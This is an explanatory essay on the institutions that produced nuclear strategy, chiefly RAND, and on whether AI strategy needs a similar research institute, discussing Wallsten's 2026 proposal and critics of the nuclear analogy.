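# The institutions behind nuclear strategy, and whether AI strategy has their like

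## Who the nuclear strategists were, and who does similar work on AI

Nuclear strategy is reasoning about how states can use, threaten with or restrain nuclear weapons, given what each expects the others to do. It dates from August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and nobody had a settled idea of what such a weapon was for. Over the next twenty years a few dozen civilians, most of them American, developed most of the concepts governments still use to discuss it. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, which became the model for the think tank, an organisation that does policy research for governments or the public and does not teach ordinary students.

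Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) would like to repeat what RAND did. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes a research institute modeled partly on RAND, because he finds no vocabulary for governing AI comparable to the one for nuclear strategy. Whether anyone can repeat RAND's work depends on what produced the nuclear ideas. Historians and strategists disagree about that, and about how good and influential the ideas were.

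### Three ideas and six people

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old professor at Yale, was working on naval strategy when he saw the headline about Hiroshima. Within days he dropped that work and started a book on the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013). Many intelligent people around him thought that military policy no longer mattered. Those who did consider the bomb's military uses mostly saw it as a weapon of aggression, and concluded that a country unwilling to strike first was bound to perish. Brodie recalled in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that few other civilians were interested in strategy then, so it fell to him to publish the first analytical paper on nuclear strategy, in the autumn of 1945. He expanded it into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946).

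Brodie's answer was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. He pointed out that older weapons could also destroy a city, and that the bomb did it faster. But an aggressor who must expect the same in return gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days before it loses its own, and no victory would be worth that loss. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it is enough, or even just the attacker's belief that there is a good chance. Having more bombs than the other side therefore matters rather little, and a country's first task is to make sure that it could still retaliate after an attack. Brodie wrote that the military had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

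In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst trained in mathematical logic, explained why ensuring retaliation was the hard part of nuclear deterrence. He argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", and the weapons that provide it make up a second-strike force. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the United States scattered those bombers over ten bases, in the strongest shelters anyone could build, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. Besides surviving, a second-strike force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, and after an attack somebody must be able to order the retaliation. The bombers or missiles then have to reach enemy territory, get through its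 defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, described the opposite case in a passage that the Hudson Institute, which he later founded, has reprinted. If each side could destroy most of the other's weapons on the ground, each would have a reason to attack first and would know that the other did too. A government that wanted no war might then attack because it expected to be attacked. Kahn thought that even a minor crisis or an accident could lead to war under these conditions. If the Americans are confident that their forces would survive, they can wait, and the Soviets, knowing this, can wait too. A country may therefore have an interest in the safety of its enemy's weapons.

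Three other strategists come up often. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, founded game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He became a part-time consultant to RAND in December 1947. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton and then at RAND, argued that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and that few would believe a threat to answer a small attack with all-out nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist, helped administer the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, before turning to the theory of bargaining. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, he had no military experience; both the Army and the Navy had found him physically unfit.

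Only Brodie, of the six, was already a student of strategy in August 1945. They did not form a single school of thought either. Kahn studied how to fight and survive a nuclear war, while Brodie considered deterrence the only rational course, and Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* describes the two as colleagues who became rivals. They did not all belong to RAND, and Brodie was on its senior staff only from 1951 to 1966, according to INFORMS's *Bernard Brodie at RAND*. Schelling's *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979) lists Yale, Princeton, MIT and Harvard alongside RAND as the places where the new profession grew up.

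### How RAND began

RAND grew out of the wartime practice of having scientists work out how to use weapons as well as invent them. The teams that did this mixed physicists with zoologists, economists and anyone else who could reason from data. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives an example. British aircraft were damaging few German submarines because their depth charges exploded a hundred feet down, the depth a submarine could reach with two minutes' warning. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues saw from combat records that pilots had already lost sight of submarines that deep, and that the ones they could still hit had dived only about twenty-five feet. Coastal Command set the charges shallower, and captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

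General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, expected to lose his civilian experts to universities and industry as soon as the war ended. On 30 September 1945 Franklin Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company who advised Arnold, proposed that Douglas house an independent group of civilians to help the air forces plan future weapons. Arnold had already ruled out a university, because the work needed classified information, and a government office, because civil service pay was too low. He also had doubts about industry, since a firm that both advised the air forces and sold them aircraft would have a conflict of interest. But Donald Douglas, the head of the company, was an old hunting friend whose daughter had married Arnold's son. The next day, at an air base near San Francisco, Arnold pledged ten million dollars of unspent wartime research money. The group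 was named RAND, for "research and development", though it never produced a weapon.

INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* dates it to 1946. By March 1946, Project RAND was running as a separate division of Douglas. The fullest account is the historian David Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), which quotes the contract's central promise that RAND would provide "independent objective analyses". RAND's first report, in May 1946, was a design for an artificial satellite. In under two years, by Hounshell's count, RAND had more than two hundred professionals, from aerodynamicists to psychologists, though American Heritage gives a staff of 150 in the fall of 1947. The average age in 1950 was under thirty, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*.

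Very little of this early work was strategy. Hounshell's list of topics includes atomic engines for aircraft, titanium and the damage that nuclear bombs do. The economists and social scientists who would ask what the bombs were for arrived in large numbers only after 1947.

The conflict of interest that had worried Arnold ended the arrangement. By 1948 managers at Douglas had concluded that RAND was hurting the company's chances of winning aircraft orders, because the Air Force (a separate service since 1947) was taking privileged advice from a division of one of its suppliers. RAND's researchers felt out of place in a firm that made its living by selling products. The Air Force's chief of staff approved a separation in February, and on 14 May 1948 RAND became a non-profit corporation independent of Douglas, with help from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force still paid for most of its work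 until 1962. RAND's staff liked to call it "a university without students". The core of their work was systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by cost and effect under uncertainty.

Unlike professors, many of the nuclear strategists could read military secrets. A security clearance is official permission to see secret government information. Officials grant clearances to individuals at different levels, so two colleagues in one building may be allowed to see quite different things. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear data, had its own clearance, called Q. Until July 1947 it refused everyone at RAND the special clearances that bomb research required, but it then cleared a few analysts under pressure from LeMay. An electronic door later separated RAND's physicists from the other divisions. A clearance also does not give access to everything at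 its level. In the winter of 1951-52, four RAND analysts studied what the hydrogen bomb would do to cities and armies, and some of the physicists who did calculations for them did not know the study existed.

### Who does similar work on AI

AI strategists are the people in think tanks, universities, companies and governments who study how states and firms should act as AI grows more powerful. They work in four kinds of organisation, the most familiar being think tanks and university centres, such as RAND. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* studies artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It employs technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists, and has run hundreds of games in which officials and executives act out a crisis caused by advanced AI. RAND, rather than the Air Force, initiates this work and pays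 for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts. RAND says donors have no influence on the findings. The nearest university equivalent is a centre such as Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, which joined RAND in commissioning the papers behind *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, have begun to do such work in-house. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up the Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder, it began with about thirty people, including machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Anthropic says the institute is distinguished by its access to information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Like RAND before 1948, it sits inside a company with a commercial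 stake in its subject. Its programme is only partly strategic. Anthropic lists four research areas: jobs and the economy, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in use, and the use of AI to develop AI. None of them is about how rival states might threaten or restrain one another, although the second and fourth come close.

Governments have built institutes of their own, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the leading example. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed body dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It tests the most powerful models before their release, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes. This requires model access, which is permission for outsiders to test or inspect an AI model, including one not yet released. In October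 2026 the government gave the institute a further £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists among its security measures.

The institute's findings can reach the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is expert testimony about a technology, closer to a physicist's report on bomb damage than to Brodie's essay on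 its implications.

People move between these bodies much as the nuclear strategists did. Brodie went from Yale to advise the Air Force's chief of staff on bombing targets, and then to RAND. Jade Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer until September 2026. She then became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

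Philanthropic funders are the fourth kind. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for a report on AI and nuclear risk that the Federation of American Scientists published in March 2026, and for the workshop behind it. Since 2024 the charity has also graded the leading AI companies on how they handle risk. Wallsten reports that the best of seven companies in its 2025 assessment got a C+.

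### What counts as new, and what might explain it

With so many people at work, readers need a test to tell new strategic thought from competent commentary. Strategic thought, about nuclear weapons or AI, is reasoning about how rivals can use a powerful technology, threaten each other with it or restrain it, given what each expects of the others. It counts as new if it introduces a concept or method not already in use and changes what other analysts ask or what planners do. Calling the competition between American and Chinese AI firms an arms race does not qualify, even if many ministers do it, because the concept is old. An ingenious model of that competition does not qualify either if nobody takes it up.

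The test does not measure whether an idea was wise. Brodie suggested in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might stop a Soviet army on the battlefield without any attack on cities, and he later changed his mind. The test also favors older work. Wohlstetter wrote in 1958, thirteen years after Hiroshima, that people had begun to see the importance of the difference between striking first and striking second only "in the last year or two". An AI concept from 2025 has had far less time to change anyone's plans. Some of the evidence is also secret. RAND briefed only people with the right clearances on its hydrogen bomb study, and AI companies and governments also keep some of their analysis private.

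Four features of early RAND may explain its success. It had enough money to work for several years without showing early results. It had access to secret information, which was Arnold's reason for not choosing a university. It mixed disciplines, as the wartime teams had done. And its sponsor could act on its advice. In the late 1940s the Air Force was the only service with the atomic bomb, so advice on Air Force policy was in effect advice on national policy.

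RAND had all four at once, so it is hard to tell from RAND alone which of them mattered. Yale published Brodie's first paper in the autumn of 1945, openly and as the work of one scholar, before Project RAND had a contract. The idea of deterrence, at least, did not depend on RAND. The ideas of second-strike forces and crisis stability might have, and so might the methods that RAND's analysts used to study them.

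## The case for a new research institute modelled on RAND

If RAND produced the ideas of second-strike forces and crisis stability, a field without a similar institution may lack such ideas. The economist Wallsten makes this argument about AI in a March 2026 paper. He compares AI to nuclear weapons because people faced both without the concepts to understand them, but he does not claim that AI is as dangerous. On his account, the first American responses to the bomb were either naive, like the Baruch Plan to hand nuclear materials to an international authority, or reckless, like the calls to attack while only the United States had the bomb. RAND and researchers close to it then worked on the problem for about fifteen years. He thinks their vocabulary made later agreements possible, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

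### A field without a vocabulary

Wallsten argues that AI policy has no equivalent. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings: making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, testing models for dangerous abilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to oversee the companies. He thinks people who use the phrase differently talk past one another, and that this helps explain several failures. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures before companies trained large models. President Trump revoked an order of President Biden's that made developers report on such models. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration.

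The Paris case fits this explanation badly. By Wallsten's own account, the British thought the text too weak on security and the Americans thought it went too far towards regulation. Both seem to have understood the text but wanted different things from it. A better vocabulary can help governments that share an interest and can't see how to act on it, such as two nuclear powers that both fear a surprise attack, but it helps less when governments disagree about whether to act at all.

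Wallsten's stronger complaint is about research. Few studies measure whether a summit, a code of conduct or a safety institute changed what any company did. Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, such as monitoring the chips and electricity that large training runs need, but few people have studied which checks rival states would accept. He considers the research on rivalry the most serious gap. In the standard mathematical model, from Stuart Armstrong's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), competing teams trade safety for speed. Later models add the effects of sharing information. According to Wallsten, these models have little basis in data and, unlike deterrence theory, have not given officials a set of terms to reason with.

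### Why an existing body would not do

Wallsten argues that government bodies are too exposed to politics. His main example is the US AI Safety Institute, which had a budget of $10 million. In June 2025, less than two years after its founding, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. He says the British institute "suffered a similar fate" because the British government renamed it too. That judgement looks wrong now, given the institute's new funding and its direct line to the Prime Minister.

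Universities can close a centre that does not fit their rules, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Wallsten would therefore make the new institute freestanding. He writes that RAND "was structured this way from the start," though it spent its first two years inside Douglas Aircraft. Company-funded bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, tend to produce guidance that all their members can accept. Relying on a single donor is also risky, because the work stops if the donor leaves.

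He also describes a failure that is harder to notice, in which organisations drift towards what they can measure and researchers with no central question produce clever work on problems that may not matter. He thinks this drift is why the AI safety institutes test models. He writes that the aim of making catastrophic war less likely kept RAND's research focused, and that AI governance has no such aim.

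RAND is the hardest existing body to rule out. Wallsten grants that parts of it do valuable work on AI, but he says that short grants and divided missions prevent a sustained programme. Yet RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI already describes its job as developing "rigorous frameworks and strategies" for the path to AGI. Some of RAND's analysts also share his complaint about the debate. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete strategies. They start from two things they think humanity needs: a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among rival powers to make that possible. So people at RAND are already attempting the work, whether or not it produces concepts that others adopt.

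### Fourteen scholars and an endowment

The institute that Wallsten proposes would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and about a dozen other staff. Twenty to thirty visitors a year would stay for three to six months, so that professors could contribute without giving up their posts. RAND had a similar arrangement with von Neumann. According to Prasad and Schneider, it paid him $200 a month, an average salary at the time, for the thoughts he had while shaving.

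The institute would have no research programme managers. It would appoint each scholar individually and let them choose their own questions within a shared set, because Wallsten believes that Schelling, Wohlstetter, Brodie and Kahn worked as peers rather than under programme directors. Wallsten's account is partly right. Prasad and Schneider report that RAND's department heads received budgets to spend as they saw fit, and that its leaders largely let researchers organise themselves. But Wohlstetter led the study of air bases that made RAND's name, and *Life* called him the leader of RAND's "general war studies" in a 1959 caption.

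Wallsten would put the institute well away from Washington and Brussels, much as RAND was based in Santa Monica. He thinks staff in a capital would spend their time building contacts and become part of the system they were meant to study. One senior employee would follow the policy calendar and get the right paper to the right official in time. Editors would work with the scholars on the research itself, because he thinks the simplified summaries think tanks usually publish leave out the caveats that made the work valuable.

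The money would come mainly from the frontier AI companies, as an endowment of about $250 million that they could not take back. At a 5 per cent return this would yield $12.5 million a year, slightly more than the $11.6 million the institute would cost to run. Donors would have no seats on the board and no veto. Wallsten cites as a precedent Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content and is funded by a $280 million trust that Meta cannot reclaim. He also argues that the companies have a reason to contribute. Competition pushes each of them to relax its safety commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but all of them would suffer if a preventable accident led to harsh regulation or destroyed public trust.

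The endowment is the weakest part of the plan. In his detailed budget, Wallsten assumes that the institute will have no endowment income and will rely on foundation money, government grants and membership fees. His closest model, the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later it runs on $9 to $11 million a year and often makes a loss. Without the companies' gift, the new institute would depend on the yearly fundraising that he blames for weakness elsewhere.

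The scholars would not need access to AI companies' models or training data. Wallsten writes that the physicists at Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND worked out how to live with it. In his view, Schelling and Wohlstetter needed to know only in broad terms how destructive the weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what each side stood to gain. A study of rivalry in AI would likewise be about companies, governments and their incentives. Doing without access would also keep the institute from depending on the companies' goodwill.

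Of the four features that may explain early RAND's success, this design keeps long-term funding and a mix of disciplines. It deliberately gives up secret information, and it has no sponsor that can act on its advice the way the Air Force could act on RAND's. Wallsten hopes that regulators, insurers and international bodies will build the institute's concepts into their own procedures. If the research had not informed a single decision by a government or company after five years, he would revise the design or abandon it. For RAND, the same deadline would have fallen in 1951, three years before it published its study of air bases.

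### The objections he raises himself

Wallsten acknowledges problems with RAND as a model. He cites Alex Abella's history *Soldiers of Reason* (2008) for the charge that its analysts made catastrophic misjudgements in Vietnam because they assumed people were rational and predictable. RAND also had enormous influence and no democratic oversight. Drawing on Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), he thinks engineers who improvised and learned from near misses did more to prevent nuclear accidents than RAND's theories did. The game theory of the 1950s could handle little beyond two players, which suited a contest between two superpowers, but AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. He also admits that nobody can know whether the same concepts would have appeared without RAND. This is the most serious problem for his case, which depends on RAND having made the difference.

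Wallsten takes seriously the view that governments should adapt the bodies they already have for aviation or arms control. He also considers a more basic objection, that AI may not be a single problem. On this view, nuclear weapons were a distinct technology in the hands of a few states, and everyone could name the catastrophe they feared, whereas AI has millions of users and its risks are mixed up with its benefits. If experts can't define the problem, perhaps governments should proceed piecemeal, as they did with the internet. Wallsten replies that the piecemeal approach also left failures that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct. He argues that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while finding out in five or ten years that the concepts were missing could cost far more. He calls the institute "a bet worth considering seriously."

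The comparison of costs doesn't meet the objection. The institute's low cost makes it a good bet only if fourteen scholars have a fair chance of finding the missing concepts, and their chances are poor if AI poses no single problem. Wallsten's research agenda offers a better reply. The scholars would begin by working out which risks need governing, and he would count it as a success if they found that some are better left to competition or to preparing for accidents.

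### Whether RAND's conditions can return

Prasad and Schneider call RAND the world's most productive research organisation between 1945 and 1960. They credit stable funding, intense recruiting and a culture in which colleagues attacked each other's drafts and managers mostly left researchers alone. They also think the mission helped RAND recruit people who already believed in the struggle with the Soviet Union.

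Prasad and Schneider think RAND lost its edge because it took on more clients. The Air Force's share of its outside funding fell from 95 per cent at the start to 68 per cent in 1959. Each new client had its own standards and tolerance for eccentric researchers, so contracts took longer to arrange and administration grew. Later RAND moved into domestic policy, and by 1972 almost half of its projects were in social science. Prasad and Schneider think that research organisations can still learn from early RAND about talent, culture and intellectual freedom, but that "the particular conditions that created them can't be replicated," because American military services no longer give think tanks huge, unrestricted funding to beat the Soviets.

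This weakens Wallsten's case less than it seems to, because he isn't asking the military for money. An endowment would free the scholars from serving many clients, as Air Force funding freed RAND. The same history is a reason to doubt his fallback plan of grants and memberships, which would bring the clients back. RAND may also have kept one of its early conditions. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Schneider and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, discuss how RAND's structure still allows researchers to organise themselves.

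Hiring is a bigger difficulty. RAND could hire the best young mathematicians of its day, but a new institute would have to compete with AI companies for computer scientists. Wallsten budgets $200,000 to $300,000 for each senior scholar, including benefits. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that one senior researcher at a top AI company earns more than the entire $10 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Economists and political scientists cost less, but an institute staffed only by them would lack the technical expertise that RAND combined with social science.

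### Other calls for something like RAND

Other proposals keep different parts of the RAND model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a body outside the civil service that works under a long-term agreement with a government agency. RAND runs four of these, three for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security. The new one would work for the Commerce Department, where it would test AI models, help write international standards and advise on export controls. Some of its staff might need security clearances. It could start with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or grow towards the size of an existing software centre with about 700 staff and $130 million.

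This laboratory would have a sponsor, which Wallsten's institute lacks, but it would also be vulnerable to the kind of political reversal that happened to the US AI Safety Institute. Because it would mainly measure what models can do, its work would be more like that of RAND's physicists than RAND's strategists.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is an independent nonprofit that shares Wallsten's belief in precise definitions. Its founders, some of them cryptographers, want engineers to specify safety properties in advance and prove that a system has them. Such definitions would help AI designers but would not explain how rival states might behave.

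Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks AI needs an individual author with the breadth of Henry Kissinger, whose *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) argued that threats of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility. He adds that academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, although it became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe. If he is right, a strategic idea could reach military planners without the approval of the experts Wallsten wants to gather.

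The US government is working much faster than any of these plans would allow. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) reports that the President's new task force on advanced AI has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Wallsten wants a decade or more for foundational work. He also cites the economist Steven Callander's argument that the longer governments wait to learn about a new industry, the more political power the industry gains over its regulation. The institute might therefore finish developing its concepts after the main decisions have been made.

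### Three claims about RAND

Wallsten argues for a single institute on the grounds that nuclear strategy "emerged primarily from one, and the concepts then diffused." In a footnote he credits Brodie's 1945 paper to the RAND Corporation, but it came from Yale. If several universities produced the main ideas alongside RAND, donors might do better to spread the money.

He also assumes that stable money made the difference. RAND was well funded in its best years, but it had several other advantages, and Brodie needed only a professor's salary to write his first paper. The claim that strategists can do without access to secrets probably holds for Brodie's essay on deterrence, but less clearly for Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable air bases. If that work depended on information only the Air Force could supply, scholars without access to AI companies may be unable to do equivalent work on AI.

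## The case that AI needs different institutions from nuclear strategy

Wallsten would change RAND's design, but he accepts that AI strategists could do for their subject what RAND did for nuclear weapons. Other writers think the comparison with nuclear weapons is itself misleading. The strongest version of their argument is that RAND succeeded because its organisation fitted the weapon. Wallsten considers the related objection that AI may not be a single problem, but the critics add that governments owned the bomb and do not own AI. If they are right, a copy of RAND would not suit AI, however well organised it was.

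### A popular comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commentary for the website War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes that writers have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. She thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won, and it has reached policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. A few months later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

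Gibbons compares the American President, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the heads of frontier AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But a launch kills people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it. She quotes two nuclear specialists, Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche, who see nothing in the nuclear world like the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power.

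Company heads answer to boards and some laws, so they are less alone than a President with the launch codes. Her point still matters for institutions, because an AI strategist may have to persuade several executives who compete with one another, while a strategist who wanted to change nuclear policy in the 1950s had to persuade the Air Force or the White House.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews English-language works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web and found 43, after excluding those that mention the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory. Some examine the years around 1945, when scientists and officials first tried to control nuclear technology. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, or with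 the international bodies and agreements that AI might need. A fairly recent group, which Hatz finds rather optimistic, looks to nuclear power stations and other dangerous industries for safety rules that one country could adopt by itself.

Scholars disagree most about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Many of the works discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress how badly the model would fit. Hatz nevertheless concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful, because people use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two to be much alike. She argues that it gives them a vocabulary for rivalry, makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss, and provides warnings about what won't work, which may include an IAEA for AI.

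Her sample is biased towards this conclusion, since writers who thought nuclear history useless for AI would rarely have produced work that met her criteria. Still, given her finding, critics need to show which nuclear arrangement would fail if applied to AI, and why.

### What the arrangements of the 1950s relied on

Most critics have the IAEA in mind rather than RAND. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that they do not divert it to weapons. The agency needs a material to measure, because its main task, according to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), is to notice in good time if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material.

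AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers could withhold, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm. But smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of restricted chips into China, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The same model can also help a bank with loans and an army with supplies, so an inspector who saw it running would learn little about its purpose. Klein and Patrick write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that countries accepted strict conditions on nuclear technology because they had no other supplier. A country that disliked American conditions on AI might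 turn to China.

Private ownership is a bigger problem for the RAND model itself. The Air Force bought, based and flew the bombers that RAND studied, so it could act on RAND's advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the view of more than sixty specialists, who discussed the comparison at a roundtable in Washington in February 2026, that the US government has only a limited direct say in how AI develops. Its say is limited because most of the investment is private. The Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, by the Federation's figures, while current investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion. A RAND for AI that advised a ministry would be advising a body that does not own the technology. If it advised a company, it would be tied to a business with a commercial interest in its advice, as RAND was when it was part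 of Douglas Aircraft.

One answer is for the government to take charge. But Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn against doing so in secret. The Manhattan Project had a single use, whereas they expect AGI to be valuable in countless fields. They also think secrecy would make the public distrust AI, as they believe the association with bombs did with nuclear power. They prefer the Apollo programme, which was civilian and public. Chessen leads work on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, so even the organisation that others want to copy includes people who doubt nuclear models. But the government owned Apollo as completely as it owned the bomb, so Apollo doesn't solve the problem of ownership either.

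The analysts of the 1950s also needed some idea of what the enemy had. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute at West Point, which tells this story, expects no similar way to detect the first AI that surpasses people in every field. This is a problem for systems analysis, because an analyst who can't estimate what a rival's unreleased models can do has little to compare costs and effects against.

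But this difference is one of degree. The same article cites Sputnik's launch in 1957 as a case where the United States misjudged Soviet technology, and Panda and McKeon write that the fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. RAND developed its methods for this sort of uncertainty. AI strategists have one advantage, since they can rent a rival company's released models and test them, while American strategists could not test Soviet bombers.

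The number of actors matters too. Deterrence as Brodie and Wohlstetter described it had two sides, and each knew whom to threaten. Klyman and Piliero point out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that there are few nuclear states, that intelligence agencies watch them closely, and that large movements of reactors, centrifuges or scientists across borders are fairly easy to notice. Once a developer releases an AI model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous material. A government can't deter misuse by threatening retaliation if it doesn't know who has the model.

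But this argument doesn't entirely rule out a two-sided model. Although Klein and Patrick emphasize how many actors are involved in AI, they also say that only a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems. A theory of rivalry between the United States and China could therefore still start from two sides, and scholars have begun to adapt the old models. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

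Finally, RAND planned against an event, a Soviet surprise attack. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security studies centre CISAC, instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the climate collapse that might follow a nuclear war. It warns that treating AI like the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's power, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

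Some AI strategists do have an event in mind, a rival building an AI far beyond human ability, and a few have adapted nuclear deterrence to prevent it. The Modern War Institute replies that people may take a long time to agree that such an AI exists. If so, planners would face a gradual process, and RAND's kind of study would need considerable adjustment to handle it.

### Certificates and inspectors

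Several of the critics prefer other precedents. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) starts from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits whether each state oversees its own airlines and airports, but leaves it to national governments to stop flights. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of the standards. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

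Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization to do the same for AI. It would certify countries that had adopted the agreed standards for data centres and AI firms and could enforce them. National regulators would remain responsible for individual companies. Participating states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Certification might require a country to apply these bans, so a country that refused could face them too. Governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcement, whereas international rules usually go unenforced because governments do not act together.

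The scheme also addresses the worry that foreign inspectors from an IAEA for AI might steal a company's secret methods. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that states used the IAEA to steal secrets. Under their plan, a company would deal mainly with its own country's regulator.

This would be a sensible way to regulate products, and it fits private ownership better than the IAEA does. But it deliberately leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so it doesn't address much of what a nuclear strategist would have worried about. It also depends on agreed minimum standards, and Trager and colleagues assume that the leading countries have working AI regulators of their own, which looks optimistic three years later. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and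 more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. Aviation isn't a complete template either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) approves of the aviation and shipping regimes but warns against simply copying existing models.

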